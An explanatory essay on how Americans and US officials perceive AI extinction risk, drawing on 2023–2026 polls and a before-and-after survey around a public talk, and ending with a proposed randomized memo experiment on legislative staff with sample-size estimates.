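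Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster, assuming that AI development went largely unhindered, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it.

The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before went up by 12 points on average, and none of them went down. Of the ten self-described experts, two went down and none went up. The experts may have already heard the arguments, or found Kestin's objections more persuasive than the newcomers did, but two people are too few to tell.

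The result shows that an uncompromising messenger can raise concern among people willing to listen to him for an hour, but not that he would raise a hostile senator's concern. The audience had chosen to attend and was already far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The study had no control group, and Soares, the speaker, helped write the paper. No other speaker gave the same talk, so a retired general might have moved the audience more or less than Soares did.

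### How many Americans expect a catastrophe

In the *Politico* poll, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. According to Anadolu Agency, 17% called this outcome "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. One person might mean a 5% chance by "moderate" and another 50%, so the 63% figure doesn't show that most Americans expect to die because of AI.

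Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported a similar result from an earlier poll, but that poll asked about a threat to civilisation, so the two-point difference doesn't show whether concern rose, fell or stayed the same. A question's wording can affect the answers more than three years of news. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, asked 3,008 registered voters whether AI was likely to cause extinction, and got less than half the *Politico* figure. Later in September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about concern, which requires no forecast, and got a higher figure.

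| Poll | Date | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | May 2023 | AI could threaten civilisation | 61% |
| The Argument (Jain) | May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| *Politico* (Anadolu Agency) | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 63% |
| *Politico* (Anadolu Agency) | September 2026 | The risk is significant or almost certain | 37% |
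| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concerned about AI as a threat to human survival | 73% |

Like many officials, Quinnipiac's respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

Party made some difference, but less than Trump's word "hoax" might suggest. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. Trump posted his attack in the middle of the fieldwork, so many of his voters may have answered before hearing his view. About a week later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a wider gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious. Trump may have influenced some Republicans in between, but the two questions were too different to tell.

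The public also seems less opposed to slowing AI development than Trump's officials are. In the *Politico* poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. Among Trump voters, 44% favoured a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China. However, respondents lose nothing by supporting a slowdown in a poll, and they might feel differently about one that reduced their pension.

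Officials could ignore these opinions fairly safely, at least until the summer of 2026. Only 6% of the voters Jain surveyed put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly, and only about 2% thought extinction likely and did.

### Why officials may respond differently

The public's indifference to the effective altruist label is weak evidence that officials are indifferent too. A voter who has never heard of effective altruism can't discount a warning because an effective altruist gave it, but a congressional aide who has worked with a Horizon fellow or read an attack on Open Philanthropy could. An aide who found the fellow's work reliable might instead trust the warning more.

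Officials also hear from people who will punish or reward them for how they respond. According to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026), political committees that want lighter regulation were spending record sums against state candidates who supported tougher rules. Democratic state legislators had set up a private group chat to share bill language and compare notes on industry lobbying. A legislator in that chat may hear about a warning from a colleague before reading it, and judge it by what the colleague thinks.

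Rutgers University (2024) researchers suggest that the most influential sources of evidence may be people already inside government, because they have established relationships with policymakers. If they are right, comparing a famous scientist with an EA-linked group could miss the most influential messenger, such as a committee's own science adviser.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, describe early American AI policy as apparently bipartisan and ask what could make it partisan. Pressure from party leaders also makes it harder to compare officials with survey respondents, because a Republican member of Congress who disagrees with Trump may lose a primary, a risk that a Republican voter answering an anonymous poll doesn't face.

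A technique that interests officials may not win their support. The Schiffs found that stories attracted legislators' attention, but Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories can reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. That result may not apply to AI, but an advocate who judged a message by clicks could think it was working while it was losing votes.

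### An experiment on legislative staff

The missing experiment would have to vary the source, the claim and the remedy separately. Researchers could write a one-page memo in 12 versions, combining these elements, and send them at random to legislative staff:

| Element | Versions |
|---|---|
| Source | A research group that states its ties to effective altruism; an eminent computer scientist; a retired general |
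| Claim | Loss of control; AI-assisted biological weapons |
| Remedy | Government-funded testing; compulsory licensing |

Staff would estimate the chance of a catastrophe, rate the remedy and say whether their office wanted a briefing. If their estimates were lower after the EA-linked group's memo than after the general's, regardless of the remedy proposed, that would be evidence of distrust. They would be showing solution aversion if they gave lower estimates when a memo proposed compulsory licensing, no matter who signed it. The general might also be more persuasive about weapons than about loss of control, which would help explain why security officials have succeeded mainly with warnings about misuse.

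For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed is roughly:

people in each group = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers typically vary. If staff members' estimates of the risk have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a difference of 7.5 points gives a *d* of 0.3. Detecting a difference that size requires about 174 people for each source, or roughly 520 for all three.

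Testing whether the effect of the source depends on the remedy takes about four times as many people, or about 2,100, because the researchers would be comparing two differences instead of two averages. That is probably too many to recruit. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators, and an earlier survey on AI reached 690 local officials, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025).

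Fewer people would be needed if each judged several memos. The political scientist Adam Zelizer used a similar design when he briefed about 75 legislators in a Southern state on real bills. He chose four of 16 briefings at random for each legislator, as he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. If staff each judged four memos on AI, and half the variation in their answers came from some people always giving higher numbers than others, about 350 people would be enough. That is roughly one reply for every 20 offices the Schiffs emailed.

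Staff would probably guess the study's purpose by the second or third memo, so the researchers should also separately analyse each person's answers to the first memo they read. With 350 people, that analysis could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more between two sources.

The sources should be real people who have agreed to sign the same text, so that researchers don't have to deceive legislative staff. A cheap pilot could use the 2023 extinction statement. Hinton, company heads and people with ties to effective altruism all signed it, so researchers could truthfully attribute it to any one of them. The researchers should probably not take money from Coefficient Giving or an AI company, because that would give critics an obvious reason to dismiss the results.

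Even anonymous answers would not reveal officials who believe a warning but oppose it for the sake of their party or donors. The researchers could also ask each staff member whether their boss would repeat the estimate in public. An aide who put the risk at 30% and answered no would be describing a problem that changing the messenger could not fix.
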